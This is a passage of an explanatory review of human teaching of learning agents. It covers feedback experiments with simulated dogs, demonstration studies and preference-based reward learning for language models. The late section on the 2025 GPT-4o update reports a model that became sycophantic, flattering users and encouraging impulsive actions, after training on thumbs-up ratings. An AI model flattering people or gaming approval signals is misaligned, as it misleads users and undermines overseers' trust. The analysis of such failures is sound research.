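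Teaching stalls if the trainer begins, as is natural, by praising the dog for going home. The dog learns what to do on tile 4 and keeps going through the door, so the trainer rarely gets a chance to teach it about the other three tiles. She has to drive it away from home first, by punishing it for going right or rewarding it for going left, and reverse that lesson later. Chuang and colleagues compare this to a father teaching his daughter to forage for berries. If he lets her stay at the first bush, she will eat but won't learn to look for others.

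A trainer who only grades each step, praising every move to the right and punishing every move to the left, would succeed with about a quarter of her myopic dogs within the 40 steps that Chuang and colleagues allowed per dog. Her first signal on a tile settles what a myopic dog does there, whichever way it moved. The dog therefore goes straight from tile 4 to tile 1 only if it happens to go left three times in a row, which has a probability of one in eight. Otherwise it depends on squirrels to get there.

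The teacher that TD3 found took 11 steps on average. It used small signals to move the dog all the way to the left and then taught it to go right from each tile.

### What people managed

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 749, after excluding those who hit a technical error, didn't finish or almost always chose to do nothing. Each person trained three dogs, one after another, responding to each step with a slider from −1 to 1 or a "do nothing" button. An on-screen "brain scanner" showed how much the dog liked each move and what it planned to do on each tile. For half the participants, the display also changed as they moved the slider, so they could preview a signal's effect before sending it.

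There were six kinds of learner. Four were Q-learners, which update the value of the step they have just taken by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(f + γ × the highest value available in s′)

where f is the trainer's feedback. They all had α = 0.9, so a new signal almost replaced the old value, and they differed only in the discount factor. The other two were versions of the action-signalling learner, which treats feedback as evidence about the correct action. One adds up all the feedback each step has received, and the other averages it.

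| Learner | Success with preview | Success without preview | Steps per success, with preview | Steps per success, without preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action-signalling, sum | 30.1% | 33.3% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
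| Action-signalling, average | 26.7% | 26.3% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

Even with the easiest dog, people succeeded only about half the time and took about 21 steps when they did, while the computed teacher always succeeded and took 11 steps.

Success falls steadily as the discount factor rises, as it did in Knox and Stone's maze. A far-sighted dog is harder to correct because its action values grow larger. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for the first three trips home and then realises that the dog has to leave. The myopic dog values going home at 0.999, and a single −1 lowers that to −0.80, so it goes left. The dog with γ = 0.9 also counts the value of being back on tile 4, from where it can go home again. Three rewards raise its value for going home to 2.46, and it takes three punishments to bring that below zero.

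### Why the action-signalling learners were hard to turn around

The low success rates of the two action-signalling learners seem odd, because Ho and colleagues' participants found such learners much easier to teach than reward-maximising ones. The two learners are also myopic, like the best Q-learner. The averaging version is a Q-learner with γ = 0 whose α shrinks with every signal, from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Both differ from the best Q-learner in how long they remember signals.

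Suppose the trainer punishes the dog on tile 4 with −1 for going home and rewards it with +1 for going left. Later, she wants to reverse the lesson, so she punishes the dog with −1 each time it goes left from tile 4. The dog will switch once the value of going left falls below the value of going right.

| Learner | Value of going right | Value of going left after the reward | After 1 punishment | After 2 | After 3 |
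|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Action-signalling, sum | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Action-signalling, average | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 |

The Q-learner switches after two punishments. The summing learner is undecided after two and switches after three. The averaging learner never switches, however often the teacher punishes it, because an average that includes one +1 always stays above −1. She has to wait for a squirrel to lure the dog home before she can praise it for going right.

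In a conference paper with the same title, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a similar reason for the summing learner's difficulty. Once the learner is nearly certain that an action is right, further feedback hardly changes that belief, so a lesson is hard to undo.

Their result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier one. On Ho and colleagues' grid, the trainer never had to teach a step and later unteach it. In Chuang and colleagues' task, she has to praise steps that she doesn't ultimately want, which misleads a learner that treats praise as lasting evidence about the target policy. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their task and participants also differed from those in the earlier study.

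The preprint concludes that people's "favorite student" is myopic and makes large updates. The experiment tested myopia directly, but all four Q-learners had the same learning rate α, so the only evidence for large updates is the comparison with the averaging learner. The conference paper instead states that the learning rate has no effect on teaching. It proves this for the action-signalling learner, but the claim isn't true of Q-learners in general. After two rewards of 1 and a punishment of −1, a myopic Q-learner's value for the move is −0.80 if α is 0.9 and +0.07 if α is 0.1. The first learner would now prefer a move it has never tried, while the second would keep making the same move.

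### Are all the dogs equally teachable?

Chuang and colleagues interpret the differences between dogs as a sign of what people assume about learners. They base this on a theorem that the optimal teacher needs the same expected number of steps for any two of these learners that start with the same preferences on every tile.

The proof compares the two learners step by step. A signal changes only the position of the action just taken in the learner's order of preference on that tile. Since the teacher can send any number, it can move that action to any position. A second teacher can therefore make the same change to the other learner's preferences by sending a different number. Both learners choose actions by the order of their preferences, not the size of their values, so they behave identically throughout and finish at the same time.

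The conference paper reasons that because all the dogs are equally teachable, people taught some better than others solely because of mistaken ideas about how dogs learn. But the theorem assumes a teacher who can give signals of any size, and people had a slider that stopped at −1 and 1. The teacher in the proof could cancel three rewards for the far-sighted dog with one large enough punishment, whereas a person needed three. A careful teacher could avoid the problem by using small signals from the start. Someone who begins with generous praise, as most trainers do, will find some dogs harder to correct than others, whatever she believes about them. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* takes such limits into account and computes the minimum teaching time for each of four levels of teacher under different constraints.

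People also didn't know the learner's update rule, as the computed teacher did, but this probably explains little of the gap. Participants with the preview could see exactly how each signal would change the dog's preferences, yet their success rate was not detectably higher than that of participants without it (p = 0.42). They only trained their successful dogs a little faster. They presumably lacked a plan, because the preview shows the effect of the next signal but doesn't suggest sending the dog away from its home.

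### How good a standard is eleven steps?

The average of 11 came from a trained program and is not a proven minimum. A simple rule does better. Whenever the dog steps left or right, the teacher punishes it just enough that it will prefer the opposite direction the next time it is on that tile. The exception is a step right from tile 1, which the teacher praises, completing the training.

Under this rule, the dog has already learned the correct move for every tile it leaves behind on its way left, so it needs no teaching on the way back. Allowing for squirrels, the dog takes an average of 1.5 steps to first reach tile 3, another 2.6 to reach tile 2, another 3.6 to reach tile 1, and one more to finish the lesson, for a total of 8.7. With the myopic dog, a teacher could do this within the range of the slider.

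In the preprint, Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because people had trained them in fewer steps than the computed teacher needs on average. They considered these successes lucky, and gave the example of a trainer who punishes every step and finishes in four because the dog happens to go left each time. But the 8.7-step rule consists almost entirely of punishing every step with well-chosen strengths, and even a teacher that needs 11 steps on average will often need fewer. The exclusion therefore probably removed some good teaching along with the luck, and it could only make people look worse.

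The conference paper shows how much worse the results were. Its 305 participants were in groups exactly the same size as five of the preprint's preview groups. The success rates also match if these were the same people and the conference paper kept only the fast successes.

| Learner | Success without the fast dogs | Success with the fast dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 56.1% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 51.5% |
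| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 42.1% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Action-signalling, sum | 30.1% | 35.4% |

The exclusion lowered people's success rate by about five percentage points and added two to five steps to their successes (18.3 steps for the myopic dog against 20.9), but it didn't change the ranking of the learners by success rate.

The comparison also favors people because the human average covers only the dogs that learned within 40 steps, while the computed teacher's average covers all its dogs. If each failure counts as 40 steps, people needed an average of about 28 steps for the myopic dog, about two and a half times as many as the computed teacher and more than three times as many as the simple rule.

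Still, people did much better than a trainer who only grades steps. Such a trainer would succeed with about a quarter of the myopic dogs, so many participants must have found the detour. Chuang and colleagues also replayed each person's feedback to 1,000 simulated dogs, after shuffling the signals the person had given for each step, and none of these dogs learned the target policy. Shuffling would not change a grader's feedback, because a grader gives the same step the same signal every time. Participants must therefore have changed their response to a step as the lesson went on. This goes beyond rewarding improvement, since they also had to praise steps away from the goal.

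### Unprompted teachers and the best examples

Teaching in the garden is difficult mostly because the trainer can't choose where the dog stands. If she could put it on each tile in turn, four signals would be enough. People who teach by example have this freedom, and researchers have tested how well they use it.

Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), began with a task that involved no sequence of actions. Twenty-four people used paper shapes to teach a robot named Simon what a "house" was. A house was a pink triangle of any size on top of a square of any size and colour. People put two pieces in front of Simon and either told him whether the pieces made a house or asked him to judge.

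The best teacher needs five examples. The first is any house, which leaves 64 possible definitions. The second is a house that differs from the first in every feature that doesn't matter, which reduces the 64 to 8. Each of the other three is a pair that would be a house except for one feature that matters, and each halves the number of remaining definitions, to 4, 2 and then 1.

Twenty-two of the 24 people sensibly began with a house, but only 2 gave a second example as informative as the best possible one. Six gave Simon enough examples to settle on the right definition, using an average of 10.7, about twice the minimum. People tended to stop too early because Simon could classify most pairs correctly while several definitions were still possible, which made his remaining errors hard for them to find.

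*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) turns to navigation. A teacher demonstrates a route, and the learner uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards that would make that route the best one. In one task, a robot on a foreign planet has to reach a star, and crossing dark ground uses ten times as much battery as crossing light ground.

The best demonstrations start where two options are almost equally good. Suppose a robot can cross either two dark squares or eighteen light ones, and the teacher shows it the light route. The robot can conclude that a dark square is at least nine times as bad as a light one. If the light route were only three squares long, the same choice would show only that a dark square is at least one and a half times as bad.

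Cakmak and Lopes drew reward functions at random and measured the learner's uncertainty as the share still consistent with the demonstrations. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces this share most. Learners given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

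Eighty people on Mechanical Turk then taught one task each. They only had to click on a starting square, and the program drew the best route from there, so nobody could fail by navigating badly. Half were asked to choose the most informative paths but given no other advice, and only 5 of these 40 chose an optimal set of demonstrations. Common mistakes on the task included assuming that the longest route must be the most informative and starting very close to the goal.

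### How much instructions help

The other 40 people in Cakmak and Lopes's study also read a short explanation that advised them to show all types of terrain and to pick places where the robot has several reasonable options, because a choice between a good route and an obviously bad one reveals little. Seventeen of them chose an optimal set.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Uncertainty left, unguided | Uncertainty left, guided | Uncertainty left, algorithm |
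|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both types of ground cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2: dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3: two goals of equal value | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4: one goal worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the explanation closed about two fifths of the gap between unguided people and the algorithm. With ten people per cell, the results for individual tasks are uncertain. According to the paper's text, the difference was significant only in Task 3, but the test results in its table indicate that it was significant in Task 2 (p < 0.05) and just short of significance in Tasks 3 and 4.

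Cakmak and Thomaz had also tried instructing teachers. Twenty people taught a simulated Simon the concept "house" without advice and then taught him a second concept, "ice cream". Before the second concept, ten of them were told only to use as few examples and questions as possible, and the other ten received a three-step explanation of the optimal strategy. Simon's accuracy over the first five examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.42 before any advice, 0.52 after the request to be brief and 0.72 after the explanation, compared with an optimum of 0.82. The explanation closed about three quarters of the gap to the optimum, and the request closed about a quarter. Both groups had the same practice, so the difference between them (p < 0.05) is due to the explanation.

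Only 1 of the 10 people who knew the strategy carried it out in five examples. Seven followed the part about positive examples, but most went wrong on the negative ones. When teaching "ice cream", a circle on top of a yellow triangle, people would, for example, show the robot Simon a circle on a green triangle and then one on a pink triangle. The second example gave the robot no new information. After the green triangle, they should have gone back to yellow and changed the next feature. In both groups, fewer people fully identified the concept than before the advice. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that those who tried to be brief stopped too soon. They propose that people supply the positive examples and let the robot ask about the rest.

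### A correction to the algorithm

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Brown and Niekum show that Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm, the standard used in the navigation study, often stops too early.

- It minimises uncertainty about the reward, and no particular level of uncertainty guarantees that the learner will behave well.
- It estimates the uncertainty by drawing reward functions at random, which becomes unreliable when the reward depends on many features.
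- If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the learner can conclude that their values are exactly equal. Random draws almost never satisfy an exact equality, so the estimate drops to zero and the algorithm stops, even if many different rewards are still possible.

Brown and Niekum's replacement algorithm starts from the target policy. It lists every comparison between actions that the learner must get right to arrive at that policy, and deletes those that follow from others. Then it repeatedly chooses the demonstration that covers the most remaining comparisons, until none are left. Brown and Niekum tested both algorithms on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

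| Algorithm | Demonstrations chosen | Wrong actions by the learner | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 random draws | 5.2 | 31% | 568 seconds |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million random draws | 8.5 | 19% | 10,291 seconds |
| Brown and Niekum | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The older algorithm looks more efficient only because it stops before it has fully taught the learner. Someone who gave 17 well-chosen demonstrations on these grids would seem half as good as the older "optimal" teacher despite teaching far better.

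The correction probably matters less for the 80 people in the user study. Their maps had only three features, and Brown and Niekum found that when the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the older algorithm consistently falls short only with about ten or more features. The count of optimal teachers could still change on a map with ties. The benefit of the explanation doesn't depend on the algorithm in the same way, because Cakmak and Lopes measured the uncertainty left by both groups on the same scale.

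### Feedback for the teacher

When people are taught a principle before the lesson, they have to apply it on their own. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) tested correcting them as they taught. Novices showed a robot arm how to move to a target by indicating the force to apply in a series of positions that the program had chosen. After each demonstration, half of them saw an arrow showing the force they had given next to one showing the force an optimal teacher would have given. The others saw only how the robot moved after training.

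In the simulated version, with 32 participants, the error of the guided teachers' robots fell by about 69% over eight rounds, while the unguided teachers' robots did not improve. The unguided result is more informative about human teaching, because those participants saw the results of their teaching eight times with no detectable benefit. The guided group's progress could partly reflect copying the arrows, so the important tests came after the arrows were removed. Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 79% in teaching ability, and of 64% on a skill the participants had not been trained to teach.

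The program can draw the arrows only if it already has the correct behaviour, in which case it could teach the robot without a person. The method is therefore useful only if people apply what they learn to skills for which the program doesn't have the correct behaviour. The skill in the transfer test was similar to the practised one, with the arm reaching a line instead of a point.

A robot can also guide its teacher by choosing the starting positions itself. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), by Hou, Eiben and colleagues, presents a method in which the robot first requests demonstrations that start close to the goal, then moves the starting point further away. Teachers do not have to choose where to start, which Cakmak and Lopes's participants found difficult, and they avoid the sudden jumps between situations that occur when a robot asks about whatever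 it is least sure of. In a study with 26 people, the method took less of the teachers' time and led to fewer failed demonstrations than another method in which the robot requests demonstrations. Participants also taught better afterwards, when the robot no longer guided them, including on tasks they had not seen.

### Learners that expect a good teacher

A designer who knows the optimal teaching strategy can also build it into the learner. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm looks for a reward that makes the teacher's demonstrations both correct and well chosen. If a teacher shows a robot one route through a corridor with coloured squares, an ordinary learner accepts every reward under which that route is best. Brown and Niekum's learner also concludes that black and orange squares are equally good, because a teacher who preferred black would have chosen a route that showed this better. On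 a ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary one.

However, the demonstrations in that test came from Brown and Niekum's own teaching algorithm, so they were as well chosen as the learner assumed. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) describes a test of a similar idea with 20 university students as teachers. When the students taught, a learner that assumed its teacher was helpful did better than a naive one. When a program chose the examples at random, the advantage vanished and the results varied much more, because the learner treated random choices as informative. Human teachers fall somewhere between optimal and random, and a learner that expects optimal demonstrations would have been wrong about 35 of the 40 unguided teachers in Cakmak and Lopes's study.

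## What follows for systems trained on human ratings and comparisons

A learner that assumes an optimal teacher needs someone who is trying to teach it. The people whose judgements shape today's language models interact less directly with the learner than the dog's trainers did. They usually just pick the better of two outputs, and the learner never receives their choices directly. In this setup, some of the habits that made praise and criticism hard to learn from disappear, but others remain.

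### From choices to a reward

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a learner's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A program then fitted a reward model, which assigns a number to every step, by assuming that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total predicted rewards. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the predicted rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the learner to maximise the predicted reward.

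The same assumption still dominates, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). In the best-known language-model systems, a "clip" is one whole answer, so each total contains only one number.

This procedure uses two of the four readings of feedback in turn. While the program fits the model, it treats each choice as a message about what the person values. Ten identical choices only make the program more certain, just as repeated praise only makes the action-signalling learner more certain. After fitting, the program treats the model's output as a reward to maximise, and the problems of that reading can return.

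Comparisons remove the trainers' bias towards praise, because each one has a winner and a loser, so a generous judge and a harsh one can give the same answers. Requiring judges to answer every question also removes the need to interpret silence. Both problems remain with the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply, which users can press as generously as they like or ignore.

### What a comparison cancels

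Comparisons may also remove the moving baseline. Suppose a person judges an action by its advantage, as COACH assumes, so that the standard rises as the learner improves. For two actions a and b in the same state, the difference is

A(s, a) − A(s, b) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − [Q(s, b) − V(s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

V(s), which represents what the learner usually achieves, no longer appears. The example of the three dogs on the two-row grid shows the effect. Stepping left and taking the long way round was worth −7, and going straight up and along the top row was worth −5.

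| Dog's usual route | Advantage of stepping left | Advantage of going up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (−13) | +6 | +8 | 2 |
| Alright (−7) | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Good (−5) | −2 | 0 | 2 |

As the dog improves, a trainer who rates the step to the left goes from praising it to criticizing it, while a trainer who compares it with the step up prefers the step up by the same margin every time.

Standalone ratings still depend on the baseline. Suppose an answer is worth 5 to a user whose chatbot usually gives answers worth 3, and the user's probability of pressing thumbs-up follows the same S-shaped curve as above. The answer's advantage is 2, so the probability is 88%. After the chatbot improves to an average of 6, the same answer has an advantage of −1 and a probability of 27%. If the user instead compares it with an answer worth 4, the probability of choosing it is 73% both before and after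 the improvement.

The baselines cancel only when both actions start from the same state. If one clip begins on tile 2 and the other on tile 4, their different baselines remain in the difference, and either can change as the learner gets better at that part of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the two clips share a starting state, but not every study does.

The second limit is that Q(s, a) depends on what the learner does next. Suppose the bad dog hasn't learned to stay on the top row. If it goes up, it takes one step to the right, drops onto the green tiles and walks through them to the goal, for a total of −15. Walking straight through the green tiles totals −13, so a trainer who allows for what this dog will do next should prefer the step into the green. Once the dog has learned to stay on the top row, going up is worth −5 and the preference reverses. Each preference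 was right for the dog at the time, but a program that pools them has contradictory data.

The second limit doesn't apply to a single answer with nothing after it, because the answer's value doesn't depend on any later action. It also doesn't apply when a judge compares two finished attempts from the same start, though the judge's choice then doesn't show which step made the difference. The limit does apply to an agent's unfinished work, and to conversations where an answer is meant to achieve something several turns later. For example, if one attempt by a coding agent has patched a failing test and another has begun to rewrite the whole module, which start is better depends on whether this agent can finish the rewrite.

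All this is deduced from the advantage formula. MacGlashan and colleagues varied the dog's history but collected ratings rather than comparisons. The studies of regret described below collected comparisons, but not from people watching a learner improve. A direct test would show people the step to the left and the step up, side by side, after two episodes with a bad, an alright or a good dog. If the deduction is right, the share who choose the step up should be about the same in all three groups. If it differs, the dog's history is affecting people's choices through something other than a shared baseline.

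### What a comparison cannot tell the learner

Removing the baseline also removes information about whether either option was any good. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount and leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so these comparisons cannot determine the constant.

As in continuing tasks, adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm when every attempt lasts the same number of steps. But if a task gives −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal, a reward of +1 per step fits comparisons of equal-length clips equally well, and a learner that maximises it will avoid the goal for as long as it can, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The dog outside the house had the same incentive, but there the cause was overly generous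 praise. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every attempt to the same length. In their own grids, where attempts could end early, the usual method did catastrophically badly without a correction.

The summed-reward model has two other proven gaps. First, a judge's choices may not show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option gives 0. A judge who always picks the larger total prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, and would make the same choices if the prize were 9, even though the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Second, single-step clips contain no later reward to discount, so the designer can't infer the discount factor from choices between them and has to supply it.

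### Judging the decision instead of the total

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The stars mark values under the optimal policy, and a clip's regret is the sum over its steps. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, suppose one clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Each has a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the learner wasted two steps and must now retrace them. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

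Regret is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, but it is not the advantage in COACH. Its baseline is the best possible behaviour rather than the learner's usual behaviour, so the baseline stays the same as the learner changes, and regret is closer to a judgement of the action than to a comment on progress. The step to the left has a regret of 2 whichever dog takes it. That fits the criticism people gave the step after an alright or a good dog, but it can't explain why ratings differed so much after a bad one.

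To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

| Model of people's choices | Prediction error (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
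|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the error into a geometric average probability. The regret model predicts better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Knox and colleagues had made the best route hard to find from most squares, which puts a model that assumes people can recognise it at a disadvantage.

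The difference mattered more for learning. When Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 choices or more, both models always did. But the researchers had gathered a second batch of comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than moving at random without it.

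Regret also solves the problem of the unknown constant. The best action in each state always has a regret of 0, so adding a constant to the reward changes which clips people should prefer whenever it changes the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove that if people's choices follow regret, the regret model always recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, given unlimited data covering every pair of clips.

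### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret, a designer who assumes they judge by summed reward has the wrong model of them, yet the usual method often works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) sets out to explain why. The fitting procedure is the same under either assumption, so when people choose by regret, it finds optimal advantages, which the designer mistakes for rewards.

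Those numbers are harmless as a reward if they are exact, because the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop can have a positive total. The danger is again a constant added to every number. In the nine-tile grid with +1 for entering the house and a discount factor of 0.9, staying out of the house forever, without entering the garden, has a discounted total of −1 in optimal advantages, while going in from tile 4 scores 0. If the fitted numbers are all too high by c, the dog that stays out gains 10c and the one that goes in gains c, so staying out scores higher once c exceeds 1/9. Comparisons of equal-length clips do not rule out a shift of that size.

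This doesn't matter for a single answer, because there is no later step on which to collect the constant again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that single-step training effectively erases the difference between the summed-reward and regret models of preference. They add that the standard way of training language models can be derived from either, but the derivation from regret is tidier because the one from summed reward requires arbitrarily setting the discount factor to 0.

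Contrastive Preference Learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy without learning a reward function. When a learner is rewarded for varying its actions randomly as well as for doing the task, the optimal advantage of an action equals α log π*(s, a), where α sets how much randomness counts. The program can therefore use the learner's log-probabilities, scaled by α, as scores and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices. With α = 1, if a dog goes right from tile 4 with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.2, the program predicts that its trainer will prefer right to left three times in four. If she prefers right more often than that, the program raises the probability of going right relative to going left.

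### Whose behaviour was it?

Contrastive Preference Learning scores every clip as if the optimal policy would take over after each action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that this is a mistake when the clips come from learners of different quality. They measure an action's regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy that produced the clip. On the two-row grid, this model can accommodate both preferences about going up because it takes into account which dog was walking. A program without that information has to attribute the contradiction to chance in the environment.

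| How a person scores an action | Formula | What remains when two actions share a state |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward, for a single step | r(s, a) | Difference in reward |
| Advantage over current behaviour | Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) | Difference in Q^π |
| Regret, as Knox and colleagues define it | V*(s) − Q*(s, a) | Difference in Q* |
| Regret, as Cho and colleagues define it | V*(s) − Q^π(s, a) | Difference in Q^π, each under the policy that acted |

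The second and fourth rows give the same result when one policy produced both actions. A program that stores the acting policy with each comparison therefore doesn't need to determine which baseline the judge had in mind.

Cho and colleagues tested their algorithm on six simulated robot-arm tasks, including opening a door and picking an object from a bin. In the mixed condition, the recordings came from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

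| Method | One policy, all pairs compared | One policy, one comparison per clip | Mixed policies, all pairs compared | Mixed policies, one comparison per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred clips | 58 | 55 | 43 | 44 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 51 | 51 | 34 | 40 |
| Fit a reward, then maximise it | 63 | 69 | 52 | 58 |
| Policy-labeled Preference Learning | 68 | 72 | 57 | 66 |

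Knowing the policy helps, and the margin over Contrastive Preference Learning is larger with mixed recordings. Imitating the preferred clips and the conventional method of fitting a reward also both beat Contrastive Preference Learning in all four conditions, so replacing summed reward with an optimal advantage is not an improvement in itself. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be noisier than those in the original tests of Contrastive Preference Learning.

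The results are less informative about people because a program supplied every comparison. The program chose between clips by their estimated regret, which is the kind of judgement the winning algorithm assumes. MacGlashan and colleagues' simulated trainers gave COACH a similar advantage. The conventional method also did better on the door-opening task in every condition.

Cho and colleagues then ran their algorithm online, with new comparisons arriving while the policy was changing. In this setting, a judge's standards could shift, and the acting policy is easiest to record. Without any prior training, the algorithm did about as well on five tasks as PEBBLE, an earlier method that fits a reward model and starts with a practice phase, and it used 8.8% as many parameters. However, the results depended heavily on which clips the program selected for comparison. The judge was also simulated,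 so it had no expectations to revise. The study shows how to keep old comparisons usable as a policy changes, but it didn't test whether human judges' standards change too.

When the acting policy is unknown, Cho and colleagues assume that it would always have taken the recorded actions. This assumption did little harm when all the clips came from one policy, but a lot when they came from several. A company that pools comparisons from several generations of a model would be in the latter situation, unless it recorded which generation wrote each response.

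### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit a model instead of looking for the right model of those choices. They used a version of the delivery game and changed only the wording of the question for some participants. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to elicit choices based on summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to elicit choices based on regret.

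With nine people per version, the question about outcomes moved choices slightly towards summed reward (p < 0.05), while the question about decisions had no detectable effect. A longer intervention, in which people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback, moved choices towards the corresponding model in both cases (p < 0.01, ten people per group).

That training did not always produce a better learner. The trained people added up rewards more faithfully than the untrained group, but the rewards fitted to their choices led to comparatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves out. Even a judge who follows instructions perfectly can therefore provide data that don't determine the task.

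In another experiment, people trained on the delivery game then judged a game about a spaceship. Those trained to sum rewards kept doing so to some extent, while the choices of those trained on regret moved no closer to regret than the control group's. Untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than the choices of people trained to sum rewards fitted summed reward. People therefore seem to lean towards judging decisions without being prompted, at least in grid games whose rules they have just learned.

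Chance events complicate this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would judge the expected outcome of each clip. The wording instead moved their answers significantly towards regret. Small changes to a question can affect the answers, but designers can't assume the effect will be the one they intended.

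Raters also sometimes teach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed that a learning system would use them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Someone asked which of two answers is better may instead make the choice they think will improve the model. The two choices are usually the same, but they can differ when the worse answer is a step in the right direction, as the step away from the door was for the dog that had to learn the whole garden.

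### Thumbs up and the flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The following month, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

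The case resembles Knox and Stone's cars, which collected more predicted praise as they got worse at reaching the hilltop. OpenAI reported that users in small trials seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Approval was measured as a number that training could raise without improving the answers.

OpenAI's update is weaker evidence about how a learner should interpret approval. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may have caused only part of the effect. The case also doesn't involve a loop, since a user can rate a single reply.

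Treating a thumbs-up as a message rather than a reward would not obviously prevent a system from learning to flatter users. If users press the button because an answer agrees with them, a learner that treats each press as evidence of a correct answer will become confident that agreeing with users is correct. This systematic error is in the feedback itself, so it affects the learner under either reading. Comparisons don't remove it either, because they cancel only what the two answers have in common. If only one answer flatters the user, the flattery still influences the comparison.

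The users also differed from the dog's trainers, who had a target policy in mind. Someone who presses thumbs-up after getting help with an email may have no view about how the chatbot should behave in general. The teaching experiments are most informative about feedback from people who know they are teaching, but the GPT-4o ratings came mainly from people using a product.

### When it is safer to read people literally

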